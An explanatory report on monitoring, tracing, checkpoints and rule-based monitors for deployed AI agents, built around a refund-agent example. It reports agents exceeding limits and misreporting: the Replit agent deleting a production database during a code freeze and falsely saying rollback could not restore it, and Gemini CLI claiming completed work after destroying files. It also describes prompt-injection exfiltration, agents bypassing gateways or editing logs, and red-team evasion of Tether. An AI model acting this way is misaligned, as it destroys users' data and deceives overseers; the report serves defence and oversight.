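# Monitoring, checkpoints and rollback for deployed AI agents, and their use in audit and compliance

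## How deployed agents work and how their errors cause damage

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. Companies now let agents change files, databases, payments and messages, so a mistake that would have produced a bad paragraph in a chatbot's answer can empty a database table or send a payment to the wrong person. To limit the damage, operators monitor an agent while it works, save copies of the state it works on (checkpoints), and restore a saved copy when something breaks (rollback). Auditors and regulators can also use the records operators keep to establish what happened and who allowed it. Engineers have used most of these techniques on databases and distributed systems for decades, but the techniques are harder to apply to agents, partly because of how agents work.

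### The loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps its state. A tool call is a request, written by the model in a fixed format, to run a program or service, for example to write to a database or make a payment. The harness runs the request and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model receives at each step and consists of instructions, history and tool results. Then it calls the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from first step to last.

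Take a shop that uses an agent for refunds. A customer writes that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken. The run might go like this:

1. The harness gives the model the shop's refund rules, a list of tools and the complaint. The model requests a lookup of order 4417. The result comes back: one lamp, $40, delivered three days ago, no refund so far.
2. The model requests a $40 refund to the customer's card. The payment service returns a confirmation number.
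3. The model requests a database update that marks the order as refunded.
4. The model requests an email telling the customer that the money is on its way.
5. The model writes a short closing note, and the harness ends the run.

The harness, not the model, calls the database and the payment service, using passwords and permissions that the shop gave it. This makes it the natural place to log, hold or refuse a call. The model has no information about the shop beyond its context. If the payment service accepts the refund and the connection then drops, the context contains a timeout error even though the money has moved, and an agent that tries again may pay the refund twice.

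### Three kinds of state

Even this short run changes things in three places, and who can reverse the changes depends on the place. The agent's context and memory sit inside the harness, which can reload an earlier copy at any time. The order database is part of the environment the shop controls, so the shop can restore it if backups were set up. The card network and the customer's inbox are outside systems, to which the shop can send a correction but which it cannot return to their earlier state. Devvret Rishi of the data-backup company Rubrik made the same distinction in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, warning that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo.

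An agent can also cause damage by acting on a false picture of its environment. Vanlightly's *Remediation* retells a user's account of asking Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move some files into a new subdirectory. The command to create the directory failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and moved each file to a place that did not exist, destroying the files one by one. It then listed the old directory, found it empty, and reported that this stage of the work was complete. When the user asked for the files back, the agent searched a directory that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to sit outside the agent, because the agent would attempt the repair with the same false picture that caused the damage. That seems right, and the agent also skipped a simple check of whether the new directory existed.

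### Faults, errors and failures

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. A fault is a candidate cause of an error, an error is a deviation in state, and a failure occurs when the service departs from what it was supposed to do.

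Suppose the refund agent misreads order 4417 as 4471. The misreading is the fault, and the wrong order number in the agent's context is the error, which has not yet caused any loss. If the agent notices that the lookup returned a different customer's name and corrects the number, the error is gone. If the agent pays instead, the shop has refunded a stranger, which is a failure. Prevention aims to stop the fault, while recovery corrects the error before it becomes a failure or repairs the damage afterwards.

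Prevention alone is not enough, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long run. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* steps are right is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, that chance is 95% for the five-step refund and 90% for ten steps, and it falls below one half at 69 steps. Raising *p* to 0.999 helps a great deal, but the chance still falls below one half at 693 steps. Errors also add up across many short runs. A shop that handles 1,000 of these refunds a day at 0.99 per step should expect about 49 runs a day with at least one wrong step.

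This is only a baseline, since real steps are neither independent nor equally important. Errors cluster in harder tasks. If half of all tasks have a per-step success rate of 0.999 and the other half 0.981, the average is still 0.99, yet about 60% of 69-step runs finish without an error. Agents also catch some of their own mistakes, so a wrong step need not mean a failed run. But mistakes also make runs longer, and Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

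Once a step has gone wrong, later steps build on it. This does not change the figure of 69, which counts only runs with no wrong step, but it makes the remaining runs much worse. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company whose task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It sent the question to a different colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 agent actions, but all the damage came from the renaming and the misdirected message, the only two actions that changed anything outside the agent.

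The same pattern appears in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. The error typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents did not use that evidence in 88% of those cases. An agent or a tool noticed a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses repaired the bad state. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough to repair it in 35 of the 95 runs. These findings should be read with caution because a language model annotated the runs, and nearly all of them came from teams of agents working on benchmark questions. Since every run had failed, the data also cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail or how often they catch an error in time. Still, the findings suggest that the information needed to stop a bad run is often available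 but unused.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds and hosts software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent about nine days using it to build an app for the community. By SaaStr's account, Lemkin had not realised that the app had one database for both development and live use. He had also declared a code freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." SaaStr counts eleven such warnings in capital letters.

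The agent still deleted the database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when queries came back empty. This reply is better treated as text that the model produced afterwards, on request, with no special access to the reasons for its earlier commands, although many retellings treat it as the cause. The Stack points out that Lemkin never published the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and doubts that such a new project should be called "production". But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduces: "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database."

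The agent then falsely told Lemkin that rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. A user who believed this would have given up on recoverable data, but Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, according to his posts in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). A Replit spokesperson also told IT Brew that the company's checkpoints, its saved copies of a project, had reversed the deletion, though Fortune describes the recovery as manual. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts.

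Masad announced changes within days, and Replit's later documentation makes it possible to see what came of them:

- **Separate databases.** Replit began splitting development from production at once. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read a copy of the production database but cannot modify production itself. Changes to the structure of its tables go through when the user publishes the app. Some older apps had shared a database with copies of themselves, and Replit shut those shared databases down only on June 8, 2026.
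- **Better information about recovery.** Replit's *August 1, 2025* changelog entry gave the agent access to the company's documentation, along with a database screen that makes development and production easier to tell apart.
- **A planning mode.** Replit's *September 5, 2025* entry introduced a mode for discussing and planning work before the agent builds anything.
- **Restores.** Masad pointed to one-click restores of a whole project. As Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now describes them, rollbacks leave the database alone unless the user selects it, and production needs a separate procedure.

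The database split is the strongest of these because it does not depend on the model's behaviour. The freeze had been an instruction in the model's context, and nothing in the harness enforced it. Lemkin reported on July 20 that the agent had broken a freeze again, seconds after he had posted that freezes were unenforceable. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would fix this, since a user who goes back to building is again relying on instructions. Luckily, everything the agent destroyed was inside an environment Replit controlled; if it had emailed those 1,206 executives, a checkpoint could not have undone that.

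Such incidents continue. In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition's next season.

### How companies run agents

Most companies that deploy agents seem to know all this, and they limit how long the agents run without human intervention. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. If each step has a 0.99 chance of being right, as in the baseline above, an agent that runs ten steps has about a one-in-ten chance of making an error, and a person is close by to notice it.

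The interviewed teams also reduce risk by restricting their agents and testing changes. Sixteen of the 20 teams fix the sequence of tasks in advance and leave the agent to carry out each one. One team's agent diagnoses faults in live systems but can only write reports for engineers, and another's recommends actions that engineers then carry out. Teams whose agents can write to systems test the changes in an isolated copy first. About half of the surveyed systems serve the company's own employees, for whom mistakes do less harm and help is nearby. In effect, these companies rely on human attention for reliability, and 74% of those who answered a question about evaluation use people to judge whether the output is right.

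Pan and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as fixed rates for the industry. They recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, and collected the data from April to November 2025. The step counts have probably risen since. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which more than triples it each year. Length here means the time a person would need, not the number of agent steps, but longer tasks will usually need more steps. Commercial pressure also pushes step counts up. Fortune (2026) reported that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can make it ask permission before it acts, and that some prefer to let it decide more for itself, partly to save time.

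Once a person no longer looks at every tenth step, other systems have to take over that person's work, which consists of four jobs. The operator has to record each step as it happens, because an agent's later account of a run is also generated text and can be wrong, as Lemkin's agent was on the most important point. The operator also has to check actions before they take effect, with something stronger than instructions in capital letters. When a check misses an error, somebody must restore what a saved copy covers and find another remedy for the rest. Finally, the company has to explain what the agent did, and on whose authority, to people who were not there, such as the stranger's bank, an auditor or a regulator.

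## Recording what an agent does

An operator can record an agent's actions in three places: inside the harness, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, and in the operating system of the machine that runs the harness. When the refund agent pays a customer, the harness records the complaint, the model's request for a $40 refund and the payment service's reply. A gateway records only the request and the reply, and the operating system typically records only that a process opened an encrypted connection to the payment service's address. The less detailed records are still useful because they can include actions that the harness doesn't log.

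### Inside the harness

A harness record can show the model's input as well as its requests. It can also include events that never leave the harness, such as an employee's approval. The harness's code should write this record. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) insist on this in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

The record of each step needs the text the model actually received, or a pointer to a stored copy, because harnesses rewrite the context between steps. When a run grows long, many of them replace older turns with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the user's constraints. If a summary dropped a shop's rule that a person must approve refunds above $50, a log of only tool calls would show a $300 refund and nothing to explain it. In 240 runs with deliberately inserted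 faults, Shah and Kathrotia used fuller records to locate causes that tool-only logs missed. The checks that needed no model call took microseconds.

The harness can't record what a tool does after the agent calls it. If the tool is a command line, the harness can log that the agent ran a script, but not which files the script deleted. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script with a code commit hidden inside and runs it later.

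An agent with a command line may also be able to edit the harness's log files if it runs under the same user account as the harness. Shah and Kathrotia put the log in a separate store that the agent cannot write to. They concede that an attacker could still make an agent use a channel the harness does not log, or flood the log with events. A coding agent could do all of this, but the refund agent could do little of it because it has only four narrow tools.

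Recording an agent's actions mainly takes engineering time, because someone has to find the right places in each agent framework to attach the recording code and then maintain that code as the framework changes. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), this takes substantial work for every new framework, and the project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of it. Some vendors now supply the recording themselves. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic had added trace export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026.

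### Traces and spans

A trace is the recorded sequence of model inputs, outputs, tool calls and results in a run. Most tools store it as a set of spans. A span is the record of one operation, with a name, a start and end time, an identifier, and the identifier of the larger operation it belongs to. The refund run has one outer span and nine inner ones (the times are invented):

```
invoke_agent refund-agent         0.0 – 11.9 s
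    chat (model call 1)           0.0 –  1.8 s
    execute_tool look_up_order    1.8 –  1.9 s
    chat (model call 2)           1.9 –  3.9 s
    execute_tool issue_refund     3.9 –  4.6 s
    chat (model call 3)           4.6 –  6.2 s
    execute_tool update_order     6.2 –  6.3 s
    chat (model call 4)           6.3 –  9.0 s
    execute_tool send_email       9.0 –  9.4 s
    chat (model call 5)           9.4 – 11.9 s
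```

The names come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for such records so that a company can send them to whichever analysis product it likes. Its conventions for generative AI specify the names of operations and fields. For example, the parameters of a tool call go in a field named `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`.

These conventions are not yet stable. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, found on December 4 that everything in them still had the status "Development", which means that names can change. According to Greptime's history (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and version 1.41 split the agent span into two kinds. The definitions have since moved to their own repository, whose contents TrueFoundry, a gateway vendor, described as an unreleased schema. Such changes are a nuisance for a dashboard, but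 they matter more for a shop that must explain a two-year-old refund, since a search for the new field name will miss the old records. Storing the version of the conventions with each record is a simple precaution.

Providers can use the same name for different counts. They charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the conventions have a field for input tokens. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count includes text cached from earlier calls, while Anthropic's leaves it out. If a team copies both numbers into the field unadjusted, a heavily cached Anthropic call will look almost free.

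Engineers designed tracing to find slow and failing requests, so some of its usual settings are wrong for accountability. The conventions leave out prompts, outputs and tool arguments unless the operator switches them on. Holloran defends this default because prompts contain personal data, can exceed size limits, and often end up with a tracing vendor whose access controls are looser than the database's. But the default also means that the refund trace shows that `issue_refund` took 0.7 seconds and omits the order and the amount. As a compromise, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store and putting a pointer and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) in the record. Some products already export the full content. When set up as Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes, Claude's add-ins for Microsoft Office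 send the prompt, tool inputs and tool outputs from every user turn to the customer's own collector.

Tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money, but a shop should keep every trace of an action that moves money. Under the conventions, one span should cover a model call and any automatic retries, so that it shows the delay the user felt. For payments, each attempt should have its own span, because two attempts may result in two refunds.

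### At a gateway

A gateway is a separate program that the agent's calls pass through on their way to tools or models. It can record the full content of each request in one format for every agent in the company, whatever framework the agent uses. The agent has no access to the gateway's log if the gateway runs on another machine or under another account. However, every call has to go through an extra step, and an outage at the gateway stops all the agents that use it.

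A gateway product may keep less than a gateway could record. In Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, routing calls through the gateway is enough to attribute spending, tokens and delays to a company's own agent. The agent's transcript page shows prompts, responses and tool calls only if the agent exports its own spans, and otherwise stays empty.

The larger gap is that an agent can bypass the gateway. If the agent's code connects directly to the payment service, the gateway's log does not record it. The operator can close this gap by blocking all outgoing connections except those to the gateway, or by giving the payment service's password only to the gateway. The second measure is probably better for the refund agent, since a direct connection cannot be used to pay anybody without the password.

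### In the operating system

Any program on a Linux machine has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. These requests are called system calls. A recorder in the kernel can therefore follow scripts that the agent wrote earlier and programs that it started indirectly. The usual method is eBPF, which runs small, pre-verified programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs, without changing the applications.

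On their own, system calls have little meaning. A record that a process opened a file and then a connection looks the same whether the agent was doing its job or following an attacker's instructions. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, tried to supply the missing half by capturing the agent's traffic with the model on the same machine and matching the two streams. It works like this:

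1. One eBPF program attaches to the functions that encryption libraries such as OpenSSL use to send and receive data. It copies the prompts and replies while they are in plain text, before encryption or after decryption.
2. A second eBPF program records system calls that start programs, open files and make connections. It keeps a family tree of processes and discards everything that does not descend from the agent.
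3. A matching program links a model reply to later system calls using the family tree, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and any file names, addresses or commands that appear in both.
4. A second language model reads the joined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

In one test, the agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt got the agent to read the machine's file of user accounts and send it to an outside server, as if this were a build step. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the sequence as an attack. An ordinary tool log might have shown only that a script ran successfully.

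The team measured the slowdown on three coding tasks with Claude Code, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. The slowdown was 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling. The average, 2.9%, is the basis for the paper's claim of under 3%. The writing task went from 22.5 to 23.6 seconds, and a hosted model's response time can easily vary by that much, so three runs are too few to measure the slowdown precisely, though it does look small. The paper's claim that the matching "definitively" establishes causes is too strong, because timing is only suggestive evidence when several agents share a machine, and a process that waits a minute before acting falls outside the matching window.

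Standard products are also beginning to offer recording from outside the application. OpenTelemetry's eBPF tool reached version 1.0.0 in October 2026, and its documentation lists tracing for calls to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others.

Operating-system records have limits that matter especially for the refund agent. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) used system calls to work out what an agent's commands did, but it could not follow database queries or background services in detail. System calls also don't show where data ended up. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether has to assume that the contents moved across, although the two files may be unrelated. And when a tool runs on someone else's machine, as the payment service does, the records stop at the network connection.

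An agent with ordinary user rights cannot alter recording programs in the kernel. ActPlane, for example, uses eBPF to observe and block actions. A privileged process loads its kernel programs and the operator's rules before the agent starts. This protection fails if the agent gains administrator rights, so operators should not grant them for convenience.

### How much do real controls miss?

In November, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) made the first comparison between what runtime controls cover and an independent record of what the agent did. The researchers listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can reach the outside world, such as a call to a tool server, a direct network connection, or a job handed to the machine's scheduler. They then ran a fixed script of 15 actions, which used four of those routes, under eight arrangements of controls. Seven of the actions were tool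 calls, and the other eight directly wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials.

The test program replayed the same actions through a real harness each time, without a language model, while an eBPF sensor recorded what happened on the machine. Before each run, the control had to block one forbidden action to show that it was working. Afterwards the program compared the control's log with the sensor's and classed each action as checked by the control, bypassing it, or prevented by something else, such as a firewall. The systems tested included the harnesses Pi and OpenClaw, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the open-source agentgateway, and ActPlane.

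A gateway alone checked only the tool calls sent over HTTP, the ordinary web protocol. Pi's own permission checks combined with Microsoft's gateway covered all seven tool calls but missed the other eight of the 15 actions (53%). Pi's checks already covered both kinds of tool call, so adding the gateway gave more detail about some calls but no wider coverage. ActPlane also missed eight actions, but these were all seven tool calls and one network message of a type it does not yet intercept. On these numbers, harness checks and ActPlane together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. None of the eight arrangements combined them, but Toyoda and colleagues recommend pairing the two layers.

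ActPlane's result shows that a kernel-level control is not necessarily complete. According to Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, a control in the kernel could check at least 13 of the 15 routes, compared with five for a harness's permission checks and one for a plain gateway. But what it checks in practice depends on which events its developers chose to intercept. It can also be difficult to install, and ActPlane failed to load on two of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

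The 53% is a share of a hand-built list, not an estimate of how much a typical company misses. The harness-and-gateway arrangement would have missed nothing from an agent that only makes tool calls. "Checked" also means only that the action reached the control, which may still have made the wrong decision. guardscope measured checking rather than recording, but its result also applies to recording, because a control cannot log a decision about an action that never reached it. A good harness record is nearly sufficient for the refund agent, but an agent with a command line also needs an operating-system record.

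### The record of one payment

Here is what the shop might keep for the $40 refund on order 4417:

| Field | Recorded value | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Run | refund-8841 | What else did the agent do about this complaint? |
| Step | 2, payment call | What had already happened when the money moved? |
| Parent step | 2, model call; call identifier c-73 | Did the model request this payment, or did other code start it? |
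| Model and prompt version | Exact model name returned by the provider; refund prompt 14; pointer to the full input | Which other runs had the same model and instructions? |
| Arguments | Order 4417; $40.00; original card | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Result | Accepted; confirmation R-55209 | Did the money move, and which entry on the payment service's statement is it? |
| Authority | Refund rule 3, version 7: up to $50 without approval; account "refund-agent" | Who or what allowed the payment? |
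| Time | Sent 14:02:07.31 UTC; reply 14:02:08.01 | Did the payment come before or after some other event, such as a cancelled complaint? |

The call identifier and the result field are easy to get wrong. The call identifier links a payment to the model call that requested it, because it appears in both the model's output and the record of the payment. Nesting alone does not show this link in the trace above, where the two spans sit side by side inside the run's span. The result field needs a third value, "unknown", for a payment whose reply never arrived.

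Existing records are most likely to lack the authority field. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs against rules about the order of events, and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Spans add timestamps automatically, but the shop has to record the rule or approval that applied, in the version in force that day. Where a person approved the payment, Shah and Kathrotia would also record how many times the agent has used that approval, which would show whether one approval had been used for two refunds.

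In the earlier misreading, the agent refunded order 4471 instead of 4417. The recorded arguments contain 4471 and the stored model input contains a complaint about 4417, so the mistake was in the model's request and not in the payment service. The lookup in step 1 had already returned another customer's name, so the error was detectable before the refund. The shop can then search for other runs with prompt version 14 and compare order numbers. Tracing a mistake like this takes minutes in a five-step run but is much harder in a long one. Shah and Kathrotia report that on one benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases.

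The shop should also compare its records with the payment service's statement, which the agent cannot edit. If the statement shows a refund that the records lack, either money left by a route the harness does not log or a retry went unrecorded. If a recorded refund is missing from the statement, the customer is still waiting for it. This is guardscope's method on a small scale, and it needs no kernel access. The comparison depends on the shop's records staying as the harness wrote them, so they need separate protection against later alteration.

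## Checking actions against written rules before they run

A trace can show that the refund agent paid the wrong person, but only after the money has gone. To prevent the payment, the shop has to check the request before it reaches the payment service. It needs a policy, which is a machine-checkable rule about what the agent may do under which conditions, and a monitor outside the model that applies the policy to each action. An instruction in the model's context is not enough because the model can ignore it, as the Replit agent did with a code freeze.

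### The reference monitor

Security engineers call such a monitor a reference monitor if it meets three requirements that date from James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force. Every action must pass through it, the agent must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. The last requirement is the main argument for written rules, because an engineer can read a page of rules and test the program that applies them, while nobody can verify how a large language model will treat every possible complaint.

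Suppose the agent requests a $40 refund on order 4417:

1. The harness intercepts the request and passes it to the monitor. The payment service has received nothing yet.
2. The monitor collects the facts that the rules need, such as the tool, the amount, the order number and the earlier events of the run, and evaluates the rules.
3. If the rules allow the refund, the harness sends it. If a rule forbids it, the harness returns a refusal with the reason, and the agent can try something else. If a rule requires a person's approval, the request waits.
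4. The harness records the decision along with the rule and its version, which fills the authority field in the record of the payment.

The shop also has to decide what happens when rules conflict or no rule applies. Often, a prohibition overrides any permission, and a default applies when no rule does. Refusing by default suits the refund agent, because the shop can list everything its four tools are supposed to do, but it suits a coding agent much less well because nobody can list every safe command.

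### One call or the whole run

The simplest rules look only at the pending call. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for them, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The shop's limit on refunds might look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    amount_above_50
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The shop's programmers write the condition `amount_above_50` in a few lines of ordinary code. The response `user_inspection` pauses the run and asks a person. A rule can also stop the action, run a different action the programmer has specified, or have a language model re-examine the plan. The last response is the weakest because a model again makes the decision.

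A limit on the amount does nothing about repeated refunds. For that, the shop needs a rule about the whole run: no refund unless the agent has looked up the order in this run, and no refund on an order that already has one. Datalog, a language for querying databases, can express this in two lines:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a, order), not LookedUp(order).
Deny(a) :- Refund(a, order), AlreadyRefunded(order).
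```

The monitor denies action `a` if everything to the right of the `:-` sign is true. `AlreadyRefunded` is true if the lookup showed a refund or if the agent has already sent one in this run. The difference between the two kinds of rule appears when a connection drops at the wrong moment:

| Step | Event | $50 limit | Rules on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up order 4417: $40, no refund so far | Allows | Allow |
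| 2 | The agent requests a $40 refund. The money moves, but the reply gets lost and the agent receives a timeout error | Allows | Allow |
| 3 | The agent requests the $40 refund again | Allows | Block |

The second Datalog rule works here only if a refund with an unknown result counts as a refund. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) contains similar rules for a simulated shop. The shop's agent has to read an order before changing it, and a successful return, exchange or cancellation locks the order against further changes. Failed attempts leave it unlocked. Leaving it unlocked is sensible for a database, but if the refund agent's harness logged the timeout as a failure, the same convention would let the second payment through. The refusal should also include a next step, in this case to ask the payment service whether the first refund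 succeeded.

Some rules about a whole run cannot be enforced by checking each call before it executes. For example, a shop may require the agent to send an email after every refund. No single call breaks this rule. The violation is clear only when the run ends without an email, and by then the money has already moved.

### Deciding rules about a run's history

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, treat a rule about the order of events as a logic problem. Their system converts each tool call into an event with named arguments, a status and an output. The lookup rule then becomes one condition for every event *e* in the run:

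refund(*e*) → there is an earlier event *e′* with lookup(*e′*) and order(*e′*) = order(*e*)

VIGIL gives these conditions and the recorded events to a logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. If they can't, the run breaks the rule, and the solver identifies the event whose condition failed. If the agent looked up order 4417 and then requested a refund on order 4471, the solver would identify the refund request. VIGIL assumes that anything missing from the record did not happen, so it would raise a false alarm if the record of a lookup were lost, and would allow a second refund if the record of the first were lost.

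Checking only the order of actions does not help when the danger lies in where a value came from. For instance, a complaint might contain a bank account number and a request to send the refund there. FORGE, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, and links each event to later events that may depend on it. Its rules can follow these links over any number of steps. FORGE can therefore block an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, even if one agent read the file and another wrote the email.

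The researchers tested rules that span several agents on a system of five agents that research drug side effects. Without FORGE, the agents queried a US government database 40 times in 15 runs without the required approval. FORGE blocked every unapproved query. The agents then obtained approval and tried again, and all 15 answers were still correct, though the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59.

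Rules about origin can easily be too broad. A rule against any payment after the agent has read untrusted text would stop every refund, because every run starts with a customer's complaint. FORGE can instead check the origin of a single argument, such as the account that receives the money. In many settings the user's own request would be an acceptable source for that account, but in the shop the user is an untrusted customer, so the account should come only from the order database.

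When an agent uses a command line, the text of a command does not always show what the command will do. Tether, the system-call monitor from the previous section, therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy. It infers from the system calls which files the command read, changed or tried to send. If the policy allows all of this, Tether applies the changes to the real files and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards both. Tether also keeps a sensitivity label for each file, which copies inherit, so it can allow an agent to upload a public report but block the same command later if the agent has since copied a confidential inventory into the report.

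Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language in Lean, a system for machine-checked proofs. They proved seven properties of their policy for runs of any length, including that secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. But the proofs apply to the actions that Tether infers, and it uses ordinary code to infer them. When the researchers had an agent try to get past Tether, it succeeded in 40% of its attempts, partly because Tether missed hard links, which are second names for the same file. Fixes reduced this rate to zero over three iterations. Relying on the proofs also means trusting the tracer, the proxy and the operating system, which together are far larger than the small program Anderson had in mind.

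### Predicting a violation

All of these monitors act only when the agent requests a forbidden action. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to warn earlier. It describes the state at each moment of past runs with a few yes-or-no facts, counts how often one state followed another, and turns the counts into probabilities. While the agent works, ProbGuard computes the chance that the agent will reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if this chance rises above a threshold.

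In an invented example, the refund agent's shop has records of 98 payment timeouts. The agent requested the refund again after 14 of them and checked the payment's status after the other 84. We assume that checking the status is always safe. ProbGuard adds one to each count so that a rare step never gets a probability of zero. The estimated chance of a second refund is (14 + 1) / (98 + 2) = 15%, and the chance of staying safe is 85%. With a threshold of 90% for staying safe, ProbGuard would raise an alert at the timeout, before the agent could request the refund again.

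The Datalog rule does this more simply. Prediction is more useful where danger builds up gradually, as when a car approaches a red light. In driving simulations, where the control software was not a language model, ProbGuard warned up to 15.8 seconds before a violation at a threshold that caused no false alarms. In another scenario at the same threshold, it warned 0.01 seconds before. The researchers estimated the probabilities for each scenario from 30 runs, far fewer than their formal guarantee of accuracy requires. The probabilities also describe one version of an agent, so a new model or prompt may make them wrong.

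### What monitors catch and what they block

The tests differ too much for this table to serve as a ranking, but it shows the size of the benefits and costs:

| System | Test | Violations | Legitimate work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Risky code, household robots, simulated driving | Prevented over 90% of unsafe code runs and all violations in the other two | Blocked 12 of 80 harmless runs in VIGIL's test | Milliseconds |
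| VIGIL | 152 recorded agent runs | Detected 69 of 72 | Flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs | 4.4 s per run, including 0.3 s for the check itself |
| FORGE | Attacks through instructions hidden in tool results | Cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9% | Completed harmless tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5% | Average run rose from 5.9 to 7.7 s |
| Tether | Coding and system administration | Blocked all 344 attacks within its scope | Flagged 74 of 1,590 harmless runs | Significant, because of its system-call tracer |
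| ProbGuard | Household tasks | Cut unsafe behaviour by 65% with warnings, 94% by halting the agent | Lost about 20% of completed tasks with warnings, more by halting | Under 0.05 s |

Li and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between rules on single calls and rules on whole runs. In their 152 runs, many violations depended on earlier steps, and AgentSpec caught 34 of the 72 violations. Progent, which compiles a policy into a list of permitted calls, caught 40 but also blocked 47 of the 80 harmless runs. The researchers had chosen runs to which an enforceable written rule applied, which favours a system built to enforce such rules. On AgentDojo, a set of tests in which hidden instructions try to redirect an agent, the violation is usually visible in a single call. AgentSpec caught 290 of 300 violations on these tests, and VIGIL caught 298. An operator whose worst risks are visible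 in one call therefore gains little from VIGIL, the more complicated system.

Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones, so the false-alarm rate of 4.7% would probably be higher on new tasks. However, in 50 of the 74 flagged runs the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, which many operators would want to know about.

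Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when real violations are rare. At Tether's rate, a shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day would get about 47 false alarms. If Tether also flagged one dangerous run a day, staff would have to find it among 48 alarms.

Checking actions against rules does not always hinder legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE in simulated customer service, where three models handled airline and retail requests. The success rate on airline runs rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, apparently because the agents received a reason with each refusal and could correct themselves. Retail success rose from 86.3% to 87.4%, which is probably noise, since individual models' results moved by up to 1.3 points even on retail tasks where FORGE blocked nothing. The blocked retail calls included 24 that FORGE stopped because of where the refund would go. A typical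 check took less than a millisecond. Like these service agents, the refund agent has a narrow job and detailed written rules, so its shop can expect a better trade-off between enforcing rules and completing tasks than the AgentDojo result in the table suggests.

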